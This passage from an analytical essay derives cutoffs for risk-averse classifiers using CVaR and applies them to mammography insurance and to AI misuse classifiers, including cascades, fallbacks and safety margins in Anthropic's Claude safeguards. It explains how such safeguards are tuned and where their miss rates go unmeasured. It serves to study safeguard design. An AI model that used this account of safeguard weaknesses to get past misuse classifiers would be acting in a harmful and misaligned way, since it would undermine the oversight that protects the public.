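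Raising α removes weight from the mildest scenario in the tail. In the example this is the outbreak, which on its own would call for a cutoff of 0.25, so the joint cutoff rises as the outbreak loses weight. If the outbreak's costs were 25 times as large, it would be the worst year and the shortage would drop out of the tail instead. The cutoff would then fall from 0.33 at α = 0.8 to 0.25 at α = 0.9. With more kinds of scenario, the cutoff can move in one direction and then back as α increases.

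Risk aversion does not change the best cutoff if the ratio of the cost of a false positive to the cost of a miss is the same in every scenario. Each scenario's loss is then the same function of the cutoff multiplied by a constant, and so is the CVaR. The cutoff that minimises this function is therefore best at every α, even if costs in one scenario are a thousand times those in another. If false positives cost the same in every scenario and only the cost of a miss varies, the tail always holds the scenarios with the most expensive misses, so a higher α either lowers the best cutoff or leaves it unchanged.

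Hupman (2022), in *Cutoff Threshold Decisions for Classification Algorithms with Risk Aversion*, reaches a similar conclusion for a decision between two actions. The best cutoff for a risk-averse decision-maker is "not reliably above or below" the best one for a risk-neutral one. It depends on the share of positive cases and the ratio of the costs, but hardly at all on the size of the dataset or the magnitude of the costs. The magnitude of the costs doesn't affect the minimum-CVaR cutoff either, since doubling every cost doubles the CVaR at every cutoff, so the best cutoff stays the same. Hupman also finds that assuming the wrong attitude to risk does more damage when the classifier has a higher false-positive rate.

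### The mammography study

No record of lawsuits over AI readings of mammograms existed to learn from, so Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki built scenarios from malpractice statistics and treatment costs. They looked at two settings:

- In screening, the AI reads 50,000 mammograms a year from women without symptoms, 0.8 per cent of whom have cancer. A false positive costs $1,191 in further tests. The classifier has an AUROC of 0.85.
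- In diagnosis, it reads 6,000 a year from women with symptoms or a suspicious earlier scan, 15 per cent of whom have cancer. A false positive costs $2,516, the price of a biopsy. The AUROC is 0.90.

They assumed that 2 per cent of missed cancers lead to a paid claim. Before adjustment for the scenario, a claim costs $250,000 in screening and $500,000 in diagnosis. The 1,000 scenarios fall into four tiers, from ordinary conditions to an extreme tier in which a screening claim costs up to 32 times the base amount. They scaled the upper tiers so that the spread of claim sizes matched national figures. With α at 0.95, the tail is the worst 50 scenarios. The results are averages over 100 fresh draws of the scenarios.

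| Setting | What the cutoff optimises | Share flagged | Cancers caught | CVaR above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | CVaR | 15.9% | 67% | 0% |
| Screening | Expected loss | 0.8% | 16% | 51% |
| Screening | Accuracy | 0.01% | 1% | 77% |
| Diagnosis | CVaR | 71.0% | 98% | 0% |
| Diagnosis | Expected loss | 36.8% | 86% | 74% |
| Diagnosis | Accuracy | 11.85% | 61% | 297% |

The theorem explains the differences. On average over all scenarios, a missed cancer costs the company about ten times as much as a false positive, so the expected-loss rule flags a woman when her probability of cancer exceeds about 9 per cent. In the tail scenarios, the ratio is 82 in screening and 44 in diagnosis, so the cutoffs fall to 1.2 and 2.2 per cent. The rule that maximises accuracy ignores costs and always uses a cutoff of 50 per cent.

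Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki also prove that using a cutoff other than the one that minimises CVaR raises CVaR by at least half the square of the distance between the two cutoffs, multiplied by the smallest curvature of the tail scenarios' losses between them. For example, a gap of 0.1 on the ranked scale raises CVaR by at least 20 per cent if that curvature is more than 40 times the minimum CVaR. The increase can grow faster than this bound because the two cutoffs may have different scenarios in their tails.

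The figures of 77 and 297 per cent come from a comparison with maximising accuracy, which is a weak baseline. When only 0.8 per cent of women have cancer, calling everyone healthy is 99.2 per cent accurate. The accuracy-maximising cutoff in screening does almost exactly that, so no one would use it in practice. The comparison with expected loss is fairer and gives penalties of 51 and 74 per cent.

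Even the expected-loss rule catches only 16 per cent of cancers in screening, because the model counts only the company's financial losses, not the harm to women. A missed cancer adds to those losses only through the 2 per cent chance that it leads to a paid claim. American radiologists recall 11.6 per cent of women and catch 87 per cent of cancers, which is far better than any cutoff in the study achieves with a screening classifier of this quality.

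In screening, minimizing CVaR also increases losses in ordinary years. The minimum-CVaR cutoff has an average loss of $10.9 million a year, mostly from further tests on healthy women, while the study's inputs imply an average of about $4.5 million for the expected-loss cutoff. The minimum-CVaR cutoff therefore adds about $6.4 million to the average annual loss, but it reduces the average loss in the worst 5% of scenarios from about $33 million to $22 million. Over twenty years, the increase totals nearly $130 million, net of the company's savings in bad years.

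Whether that cost is worth paying depends on how much harm a bad year does beyond the money lost in it. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki assume that each dollar of CVaR costs a company 32 cents a year, because it has to hold capital against the risk. The $11 million reduction is then worth about $3.6 million a year, less than it costs. A screening company that already minimised expected loss would be about $0.9 million a year worse off under the insurance contract, even after counting its other benefits. A diagnostic company that had maximised accuracy would gain about $10.5 million. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki conclude that insurers should allow some companies a flexible cutoff, perhaps with a premium that depends on the cutoff.

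One proposal for companies that must use a particular cutoff is an audit trail. The AI system would log each score with the cutoff used, and the insurance policy would exclude claims from any decision made at a cutoff other than the required one.

### How far the results depend on the assumptions

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki varied their inputs one at a time. The minimum-CVaR cutoff kept its advantage, and the penalty for using the expected-loss rule was at least 11 per cent in every case but one. The cutoff itself was much less stable. Before they scaled the upper tiers to match national figures, the best screening cutoff flagged 2.9 per cent of women instead of 15.9, and the penalty for minimising expected loss was 11 per cent instead of 51. Reducing the chance of a paid claim from 2 to 0.5 per cent had a similar effect on the share flagged.

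The exception came from the curve that links scores to probabilities. The sine-based curve doesn't fit classifiers for very rare conditions, so the screening analysis used a different model, in which the scores of healthy and sick patients each follow a bell curve. With the sine-based curve and the same AUROC, the best screening cutoff flagged only 0.8 per cent of women, and the penalty for the expected-loss rule almost vanished.

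The paper lists other limits. Its model treats the distribution of costs as known, although in practice one would have to estimate it from incomplete claims data. The model also assumes that conditions stay stable during a contract, apart from a gradual decline in the classifier's quality. Choosing a new cutoff after the classifier has declined slows the growth in risk, but only retraining brings the risk back to its original level. The paper leaves generative AI to future work.

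### Average errors and actual errors

For rare catastrophes, the model's most important assumption is that each scenario's loss can be calculated from the expected number of errors. The model therefore accounts for uncertainty about how much loss an error causes, but not about whether a particular miss happens.

Using the expected number of errors instead of a random number is harmless when errors are common. At the best screening cutoff, the classifier makes about 7,700 false positives a year, and if they are independent, that number would typically vary by only about 90. But the expected number of paid claims for missed cancers in the study is only 2.6 a year in screening and 0.3 in diagnosis. The diagnostic model counts 0.3 of a claim in every year, but if claims arise independently, about three years in four would have none and the rest would have at least one. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki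 acknowledge that random numbers of claims would make the tail of the insurer's payments heavier.

The gap grows as misses become rarer. Suppose a scenario has an expected 0.001 misses, each costing $1 billion. The model treats this as a guaranteed loss of $1 million. If the miss is instead modeled as an event that either happens or doesn't, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 billion, and the CVaR at α = 0.99 is $100 million.

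### When every error costs the same

One can also take the tail over individual cases instead of scenarios. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, do this for a classifier whose loss is 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, and their first result is discouraging. If the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input,

CVaR = min{1, error rate / (1 − α)}.

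Suppose a classifier is wrong on 4 per cent of cases and the tail is the worst 10 per cent. The tail then contains every error along with some correct answers, and CVaR is 4/10, or 0.4. A lower error rate lowers CVaR in proportion, so minimising CVaR selects the same classifier as minimising errors. Once the error rate exceeds the tail's share of cases, 1 − α, the tail consists entirely of errors, and CVaR is 1 for mediocre and terrible classifiers alike.

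Choosing answers partly at random can lower a classifier's CVaR. Zhai and colleagues imagine five classifiers that are each right 90 per cent of the time and make their mistakes on different cases, so at least four of the five are right on any one case. For each input, the system picks one of the five at random. No case has more than a 20 per cent chance of a wrong answer, so the CVaR over the worst 10 per cent of cases is 0.2. Any one of the five used alone has the same average accuracy but a CVaR of 1. They prove that a randomised classifier never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic one with the same average error. They also give an algorithm for training such ensembles, and the ensembles it produced had better tail performance than deterministic models on four benchmark datasets.

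The improvement again comes from averaging, because Zhai and colleagues define the loss on a case as its average over the random choice of classifier. Once the system has picked a classifier, each answer is either right or wrong, and about a tenth are still wrong. Randomising spreads the risk of error more evenly, which helps when the aim is to avoid failing the same group of people every time, one of the uses they have in mind. It does not reduce the number of errors, so it would not make a catastrophe less likely if every miss were equally dangerous.

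### Training classifiers to avoid bad errors

The negative result depends on every error counting as 1. Some researchers instead grade errors by size and train the classifier with CVaR, which changes the scores themselves. In *Risk-Averse Classification*, Vitt, Dentcheva and Xiong (2018) measure an error by how far a case lies on the wrong side of the boundary between the classes. Each class can have its own risk measure, so a developer could use CVaR for errors on dangerous cases and a plain average for errors on harmless ones. They show that this is equivalent to ordinary training with unequal weights on the examples, where the optimisation determines the weights.

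In *Robust Cost-Sensitive Confidence-Weighted Classification*, Ali and Collins-Thompson adapt a classifier that learns from one example at a time. The standard version has to classify each new example correctly with at least a set probability, which amounts to a limit on VaR. They replace this with a limit on CVaR and multiply each error by the cost of the example. Another version handles inputs that an adversary may have falsified, such as the details on a loan application. In their experiments on real and synthetic data, the new versions consistently reduced costs.

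These methods are useful when the distance from the boundary is a reasonable guide to the damage an error causes. Often it isn't. For example, a tumour that the classifier only just misses is as dangerous as one it misses by a wide margin. Users may also still have to choose a cutoff for the trained classifier.

### Keeping the CVaR of harmful text below a limit

The nearest published work to misuse classification concerns toxic replies from language models. In Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, the aim is to keep CVaR below a target, not to minimise it. Human ratings of toxicity are reliable but expensive, and automatic scores are cheap but don't always agree with them. The method uses a sample of human ratings to choose a cutoff on the automatic score:

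1. For each prompt in the sample, the model writes several replies, and people rate all of them.
2. For each possible cutoff, the method discards the replies that score at or above it and records the worst human rating among the rest. If no replies are left, the model declines to answer and the harm is zero.
3. It calculates the CVaR of these worst ratings across prompts and adds a margin for sampling error.
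4. It picks the highest cutoff at which the result, there and at every lower cutoff, stays within the target.

Refusing every prompt would meet any target, which is why the last step is to find the highest cutoff. Chen and colleagues prove that, for large samples, the true CVaR is within the target with a probability the user can set in advance. This guarantee holds however badly the automatic scores match the human ones, although a poor match makes the model discard more replies. The proof assumes that ratings have a maximum and that future prompts come from the same population as the sample.

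*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the idea by accounting for the CVaR limit while training the model. Its guarantee requires that losses only rise or only fall as the cutoff increases, and that the data are exchangeable, meaning that the order in which cases arrive doesn't affect their probabilities. An attacker who changes tactics over time would violate exchangeability.

In *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption of a stable population. After every round, their method puts the latest loss into the expression inside the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, then lowers the cutoff if the result is above the target and raises it if the result is below. It also updates ν each round. After T rounds, the CVaR of the losses that occurred exceeds the target by at most a constant divided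 by the square root of T, even if an adversary chooses the losses.

The constant is large when the tail is thin. At α = 0.99, the terms in their proof make it more than 2,500 times the largest possible loss, so the guarantee is uninformative until after more than six million rounds. The method may converge much faster in practice. A more basic limitation is that it requires observing the loss after each round, so it can't adjust for a kind of disaster until one has happened.

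### The newsvendor's order

Outside classification, researchers have studied CVaR at length in the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must decide how many newspapers to order before knowing the demand. Ordering too many wastes money on unsold copies and ordering too few loses sales, so the order size, like a classification cutoff, trades off two kinds of error. *Newsvendor Conditional Value-at-Risk Minimisation* (2022) sets out the classic solution, which maximises expected profit, alongside one that minimises CVaR.

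Suppose a newspaper costs the seller $1 and sells for $2, and daily demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Ordering 50 copies gives the highest expected profit. If the seller instead minimises CVaR at α = 0.9, with loss defined as negative profit, only the worst tenth of outcomes count. These are the days when demand is below 10, and the best order for them is 5 copies.

The seller could instead count the cost of a mismatch, which is $1 for each unsold paper and $1 for each missed sale. An order of 50 still has the lowest expected cost. It now has the lowest CVaR too, because the worst tenth of outcomes includes days of very high demand as well as very low. The seller's business hasn't changed, but minimizing CVaR now leads to an order ten times as large.

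*Beyond Expected Profit* (2026) explains why. The two measures differ by an amount that depends on demand but not on the order. This difference can't affect the choice of order under expected value, because it shifts the total equally for every order, but it can under CVaR, because it changes which days count as the worst.

Newsvendor research has also found that risk aversion can either reduce or increase the order. When the measure is profit, as in the first calculation, a higher α always means a smaller order. *Reconciling Risk-Aversion Paradoxes in the Distribution-Free Newsvendor Problem* (2025) considers a seller who doesn't know the full distribution of demand and cares about both average profit and CVaR. For this seller, more risk aversion reduces the order if newspapers are expensive relative to their selling price, but may increase it if they are cheap.

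The choice of baseline matters for classifiers in the same way. If the loss includes harm that attackers would do without the model's help, the cutoff with the lowest CVaR can change. The cutoff with the lowest expected cost stays the same, because that harm is the same at every cutoff.

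## How AI platforms set flag and block cutoffs today

Anthropic has published how it chose the two cutoffs for one version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It set one cutoff by the share of ordinary chats it was willing to flag and the other by the share of known attacks it wanted to catch. It did not assign a loss to false flags or missed attacks. For Claude Fable 5, a more capable model launched in June 2026, the company has explained why it chose a very cautious setting but has published few error rates.

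### Two cutoffs in a cascade

Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade: a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. In one version, the first classifier was about a third the size of the second. They set the second classifier's cutoff so that, used alone, it flagged 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They set the first classifier's cutoff so that it flagged the vast majority of examples from Anthropic's red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The first classifier then passed about 10 per cent of traffic to the second.

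The cascade refuses an exchange only if both stages flag it, so its false-refusal rate can't be higher than the second classifier's. A harmful exchange gets through if either stage misses it, so the cascade's miss rate is at least the larger of the two stages' miss rates and at most their sum. If the first stage misses 1 per cent of attacks and the second misses 10 per cent, the cascade misses between 10 and 11 per cent. The first cutoff has to be low because, if the first stage missed 20 per cent, even a perfect second classifier could catch no more than 80 per cent.

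The main drawback of a low first cutoff is extra computation. In the version with two full classifiers, the first screened all traffic and accounted for about 77 per cent of the computation. Doubling the share of traffic it passed to the second, from 10 to 20 per cent, would have raised total computation by only about 23 per cent.

The final system uses a linear probe as its first stage. The probe costs almost nothing to run, so nearly all the expense comes from the second stage, and the probe's cutoff more or less determines the bill. For the 5.5 per cent of traffic that the probe passes on, the system converts both scores to log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of harm) and takes a weighted sum:

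final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

If the probe gives a probability of 0.9 and the classifier gives 0.1, the combined probability is about 0.55. If the classifier gives 0.01 instead, it falls to about 0.30. The classifier has slightly less weight, but it can still outweigh the probe when its probability is much closer to 0 or 1 than the probe's.

To test whether combining classifiers helped, Cunningham and colleagues set every candidate's cutoff to flag 0.1 per cent of WildChat, then compared how many attacks got through. Holding this false-refusal rate fixed meant that no system could catch more attacks simply by having a lower cutoff. The probe and a small classifier together let through fewer attacks than either did alone, partly because they tend to make different mistakes.

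OpenAI also uses two stages for biology, according to the same paper, but its first stage sorts exchanges by topic. A fast classifier checks whether the content relates to biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute examines the content that does. A topic filter is easier to test than an attack detector because ordinary traffic contains plenty of biology, whereas examples of serious attacks have to come mostly from testers. But the second stage has more filtering to do, since nearly everything it receives is harmless.

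### What a flag rate of 0.05 per cent measures

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The flag rate, the share of queries that the system would refuse, was 0.05 per cent. Fewer than one in a hundred exchanges that reached the second stage ended in a refusal.

The first Constitutional Classifiers had a flag rate of 0.38 per cent. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the final system's rate as an 87 per cent drop from that figure. However, Cunningham and colleagues ran their own implementation of the older design, with its cutoff set at 0.1 per cent on WildChat, and it flagged only 0.073 per cent of production traffic. The final system's rate is about a third lower than that. The rest of the drop presumably came from differences in the cutoffs, the training or the traffic.

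The summary also describes the 0.05 per cent as a refusal rate on harmless queries, while the paper counts all queries. This makes little difference here, because leaving out the correct flags on harmful exchanges could only lower the figure, and would hardly change it if serious attempts are anywhere near as rare as one in ten million. The flag rate is therefore a good estimate of F(τ), but it provides almost no information about m(τ), the share of harmful exchanges that get through.

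A cutoff chosen on one set of conversations doesn't produce the same flag rate on another. Three designs had cutoffs based on a target of 0.1 per cent on WildChat, but on production traffic the older design flagged 0.073 per cent, the single exchange classifier 0.038 per cent and the cascade of two classifiers 0.036 per cent. A platform can correct for this by measuring the false-refusal rate on its own traffic, which is nearly all benign, but it can't correct the miss rate this way because it has no comparable supply of real attacks.

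### Fable 5's launch setting

Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricted to vetted users. Fable 5, the public version, has extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor). When one of these classifiers triggers, an older Claude Opus model usually answers instead.

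At the launch, Anthropic said it had tuned these safeguards conservatively and they triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. The 0.05 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 is a share of queries, not sessions, so the two figures can't be compared directly. If each session had 20 exchanges and fallbacks occurred independently, 5 per cent of sessions would correspond to about 0.26 per cent of exchanges, about five times the Sonnet 4.5 rate. The new classifiers also cover far more subjects.

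In biology, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons, but by June it was no longer certain that this was enough. Well-resourced groups might want help with risky research, and the new model could do more of it. In one test, models of this class outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model.

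Under the expected-cost rule, a more capable model calls for a lower cutoff because it raises D, the cost of a miss, for a wide range of questions that used to be safe to answer. The broad setting also let Anthropic launch sooner, though biology users bore much of the burden. Anthropic later said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

The cybersecurity safeguards use the same design as the cascade, with a probe followed by a trained classifier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes a test on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model tries to turn known flaws in a browser engine into working attacks. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The test measured the model's skill, and the attempts weren't designed to get past the safeguards, so the result is weak evidence about how many real attackers would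 get through. The flag came after an average of 27 turns, so counting a flagged attempt as caught overlooks any help the model gave before then.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers have a safety margin too. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which the company published as the model returned after a government order had taken it offline, explains that a request triggers the classifier unless it looks very clearly safe. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any previous launch. The larger margin is also meant to absorb minor attacks, since someone who gets slightly past the classifier may obtain only a harmless answer.

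In a follow-up post, Anthropic divided cybersecurity requests into four categories and described how Fable 5's classifiers should treat each.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until there are better ways to limit access to trusted users |
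| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The safety margin lies mostly in the third category and extends into the fourth. Anthropic says it can adjust the size of the margin to be more confident of catching harmful requests. It could do this by lowering the cutoff, which adds the requests with the next-highest scores, or by labelling more borderline examples as harmful when it trains the classifier, which lets it choose the kinds of request to add. The post doesn't specify which method it uses.

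In the second category, the text of a request may not be enough to distinguish legitimate use from misuse. A penetration tester hired to probe a bank's defences and a criminal attacking the bank may write the same thing, but they differ in who they are and whether they have permission. Anthropic runs verification programmes that give approved security and life-science professionals looser safeguards. Verification lowers p, the probability that an exchange is harmful. If a request from an anonymous user has a 100 in a million chance of being harmful, and vetted users are a hundred times less likely to misuse the answer, the chance falls to one in a million for a vetted user. The platform can then answer the request without changing its cutoff or its estimate of how dangerous the answer would be.

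### Changing the cutoff, the classifier or the rules

Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards at least three times in the summer of 2026, and what it reported about the effects varied.

| Change | Effect on benign requests | Effect on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| June: retrained cyber classifier | Flags more routine coding and debugging | Blocks one reported bypass in over 99% of cases |
| August: rewritten biology rules and retrained classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Still "generally" triggers, with no rate given |
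| September: new cyber safeguards for Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer interventions per coding session | Flags essentially all harmful examples in a test set |

A platform can reduce false refusals by raising the cutoff, improving the classifier, or changing its definition of harm to allow some requests it used to block on purpose.

The August update changed both the rules and the classifier. Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company for feedback on the new rules, which describe in detail the benign uses they allow. Its diagram also shows the boundary between allowed and blocked requests moving so that more requests in the safety margin are allowed. Questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology became much less likely to trigger a fallback, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5.

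The 85 per cent figure can't show how much of the change came from a better classifier. In the invented example from the first section, raising the cutoff from low to middle with the same classifier cuts false refusals by 90 per cent, from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, but raises the miss rate from 2 per cent to 10 per cent. Anthropic would have had to publish miss rates from before and after the August update to rule out a similar effect from a higher cutoff. It said only that it had verified that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research content.

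Weighing the update's savings against its added risk requires a precise estimate of the miss rate. Suppose biology fallbacks made up 0.2 per cent of all exchanges before the update and each cost a benign user 50 cents. An 85 per cent cut would then save $850 per million exchanges. With one catastrophic attempt per ten million exchanges and a cost of $1 million per miss, the saving outweighs the added risk only if the miss rate rises by less than 0.85 percentage points. If a miss costs $100 million, the limit is 0.0085 points. A test with a few hundred harmful examples couldn't detect a rise that small.

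Even the 85 per cent figure means different things in different announcements. The August post applied it to biology-related fallbacks across Anthropic's products, while Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Only the first figure could include harmful requests that no longer trigger a fallback.

The September cyber update is easier to interpret because the company described a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code, which mainly helps people defend their own software. It still hands off requests to write exploits or to search for flaws in compiled programs, a technique more common among attackers. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, could expect about 60 per cent fewer interventions per session. Some of that reduction comes from allowing requests that the old classifier correctly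 blocked under the old rules, rather than from greater accuracy.

There is better evidence that the classifier also improved. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes sampling cybersecurity traffic from older models and using a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 did. On a separate set of harmful requests, its classifiers had reached the maximum score. These results suggest a better ROC curve, at least for the kinds of request in the tests. The harmful examples were too easy to show whether the miss rate had changed for harder ones.

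Anthropic also says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable. A wider margin on its own would cause more false refusals, so the improved classifier and the new rules must have prevented more false refusals than the margin added. Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of the less capable Opus 5, which is what one would expect if D rises with a model's abilities.

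### When to flag and when to block

The expected-cost rule in the first section had two actions, allowing and blocking. A platform that can also flag an exchange for review needs two cutoffs. Let r be the cost of a review and ρ the share of the harm that a review prevents. A review may prevent only part of the harm because it comes too late or the reviewer misses the problem.

Allowing the exchange has an expected cost of pD. Flagging it costs r for the review plus the harm that remains, for a total of r + p(1 − ρ)D. Blocking it costs (1 − p)c, since the only mistake is to refuse a benign user. Flagging is cheaper than allowing when

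p > r / (ρD),

and blocking is cheaper than flagging when

p > (c − r) / (c + (1 − ρ)D).

Suppose a false refusal costs $5, a review costs $1 and prevents half the harm, and a miss costs $1 million. The platform should flag an exchange for review when the probability of harm is above 2 in a million and block it when the probability is above about 8 in a million. Without review, it would block everything above about 5 in a million.

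| Probability of harm | Cost of allowing | Cost of flagging | Cost of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $1.00 | $1.50 | $5.00 |
| 4 in a million | $4.00 | $3.00 | $5.00 |
| 10 in a million | $10.00 | $6.00 | $5.00 |

With review, the platform therefore checks exchanges between 2 and 5 in a million, which it would otherwise have let through unchecked, and answers those between 5 and 8 in a million, which it would otherwise have blocked.

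If a review prevents only a tenth of the harm, flagging becomes cheaper than allowing at 10 in a million. By then blocking is already the cheapest action, so flagging is never best. Setting the flagging cutoff below the blocking cutoff and simplifying gives the general condition for flagging to be worthwhile:

ρ > r/c + r/D.

The second term is negligible when the cost of a miss is very high. In effect, the share of harm that a review prevents then has to exceed the ratio of the review's cost to the cost of a false refusal, which is 20 per cent in the example. If a review costs as much as a false refusal, it would have to prevent more than 100 per cent of the harm, so no review is good enough.

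How much harm a review can prevent depends heavily on when it happens. A second classifier that checks an exchange while the model is still writing can stop the answer. A person who reads the exchange the next day is too late to do that, but may be able to close the account before the attacker gets further. Anthropic keeps traffic from Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. Such delayed checks may prevent much of the harm from a project that takes weeks, but almost none from a single dangerous answer.

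When a second classifier is the reviewer, r, the cost of passing an exchange on, comes mostly from the benign exchanges the classifier wrongly refuses. In the Sonnet 4.5 trial, about 0.9 per cent of the exchanges that reached the second stage ended in a refusal. At $5 per refusal, that comes to about 4.5 cents for each exchange passed on, and half a cent for computing brings r to about 5 cents. If the second classifier prevents 90 per cent of the harm, the first stage should pass on any exchange whose probability of being harmful is above about 0.06 in a million.

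A good enough second stage also means the first stage doesn't need to block anything by itself. As ρ approaches 1, the cutoff for blocking without review approaches (c − r)/c, which is 99 per cent in this case. Likewise, the probe in Anthropic's cascade can only pass an exchange to the next stage.

The rule assumes that reviewers can read every exchange above the flagging cutoff. A team that can read only 500 exchanges a day may have to set r higher than the reviewers' wages, because each review displaces another. If reviews are equally effective across exchanges, the team can find the right cutoff by raising r until the number of flags matches its capacity.

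It also assumes that the platform knows p. On the scale from the first section, with a classifier trained on data that is half harmful and a true base rate of one in ten million, probabilities of 2 and 8 in a million correspond to scores of about 0.95 and 0.99, so the flagging band is about 0.04 wide. The best classifiers that Liu and colleagues tested had average calibration errors of more than 0.11, so a platform couldn't use a formula to set these two cutoffs from scores like those.

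### What a fallback does to the cutoff

A user who gets an answer from a slightly weaker model loses less than one who gets no answer. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic called a fallback a far better experience than an outright refusal. The smaller loss lowers c in the formula, which lowers the cutoff. If a refusal costs $5, the cutoff for blocking under the two-action rule is 5 in a million. If a fallback costs a benign user only 50 cents and gives an attacker no useful help, the platform should use it above 0.5 in a million. The lower cutoff will affect more users, though each will lose less than they would from a refusal.

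The lower cost of a false alarm also makes human review harder to justify. When a false alarm costs 50 cents, a $1 review isn't worthwhile, however effective it is. The platform does better by sending the doubtful exchange straight to the weaker model.

A weaker model may still give an attacker some help. Write c′ for the cost of an unnecessary fallback and D′ for the harm that the weaker model's answer adds compared with a refusal. A fallback is cheaper than allowing the original answer when

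p > c′ / (c′ + D − D′),

and an outright refusal is cheaper than a fallback when

p > (c − c′) / (c − c′ + D′).

If D′ is $100,000, the fallback cutoff rises only slightly, from 0.5 to about 0.56 in a million, but outright refusal is now the best action above about 45 in a million. The platform should therefore let the stronger model answer the safest exchanges, send the next group to the weaker model and refuse the most suspicious.

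Anthropic's system has a similar structure. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page that covers versions up to Fable 5.2, lists Opus 5 as the fallback for biology requests and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity requests. The Opus models have their own safeguards and can also refuse the request. The system blocks attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, with no fallback.

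A flag affects app users and developers differently. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged conversation falls back to a weaker model and stays there until the user switches back, and the original request can trigger another fallback if it is still in the conversation. The classifiers also check files, search results and other material the model reads, so something the user never typed can trigger a fallback. Developers who use Anthropic's API have to set up fallbacks themselves, and until they do, the same trigger produces a refusal. If both use the same cutoff, it can't minimize losses for both.

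False alarms also harm the platform. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Losing a customer after a dozen unnecessary fallbacks is far worse than a dozen moments of annoyance, so c may rise as false alarms accumulate.

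Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends the launch setting by comparing it with not having Fable at all. Without Fable, every request would go to Opus, so falling back to Opus on about 5 per cent of them is clearly better. This is a good argument for releasing the model with broad safeguards if narrower ones aren't ready, but it doesn't establish that the cutoff was right. Once the model is available, each unnecessary fallback withholds a better answer the company could have given.

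Anthropic chose the launch setting because a catastrophe was possible, but that reason does not by itself call for a tail measure such as CVaR. The expected-cost rule also blocks requests that are very probably benign when a miss would do enough harm, so a wide safety margin is not evidence that a platform is averse to risk.

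## Deriving a CVaR cutoff for a misuse classifier

A platform that wanted to build risk aversion into its cutoff would first need a model of its possible losses. The model below covers one year and uses invented numbers, since no platform is known to set its cutoff this way.

### One year's loss

Let N be the number of benign requests in a year and c the cost of a false refusal. False refusals then cost about NcF(τ) a year, and this total is highly predictable. With ten million requests and a false-refusal rate F(τ) of 4.3 per cent, there are about 430,000 false refusals a year, with a standard deviation of only about 640 if they are independent.

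Misses are different. Let λ be the number of catastrophic attempts expected in a year, and D the loss if one gets through. If λm(τ) is small, it is very nearly the probability of a catastrophe that year. Assume also that the platform would withdraw the model after a catastrophe, so there is at most one a year. The year's loss is then

NcF(τ) + D, with probability λm(τ),

NcF(τ), otherwise,

and its expected value is NcF(τ) + λm(τ)D.

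Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is below 1 − α. The tail then contains every catastrophic year, and ordinary years fill the rest of it. VaR is NcF(τ), the loss in an ordinary year. The expected excess over VaR is λm(τ)D, so the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives

CVaR = NcF(τ) + λm(τ)D / (1 − α).

This is the expected loss, except that a miss counts as D/(1 − α) instead of D. The multiplier 1/(1 − α) is 10 at α = 0.9 and 100 at α = 0.99. False refusals have no multiplier because they cause the same loss in good years and bad. For a single exchange, the rule is to block when the probability of harm exceeds c/(c + D/(1 − α)).

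The multiplier appears only because the model represents a catastrophe as either happening or not, instead of averaging misses as Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki do.

### A worked example

Suppose the classifier's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for benign exchanges and on 5 for harmful ones. This is a very good classifier, with an AUROC of 0.9998. The platform handles ten million benign requests a year, and a false refusal costs $1. It expects one catastrophic attempt every twenty years (λ = 0.05), and a successful one would cost $10 billion.

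| | Expected-cost rule | CVaR rule, α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 1.72 | 0.80 |
| False-refusal rate | 4.3% | 21% |
| Miss rate | 0.05% | 0.0013% |
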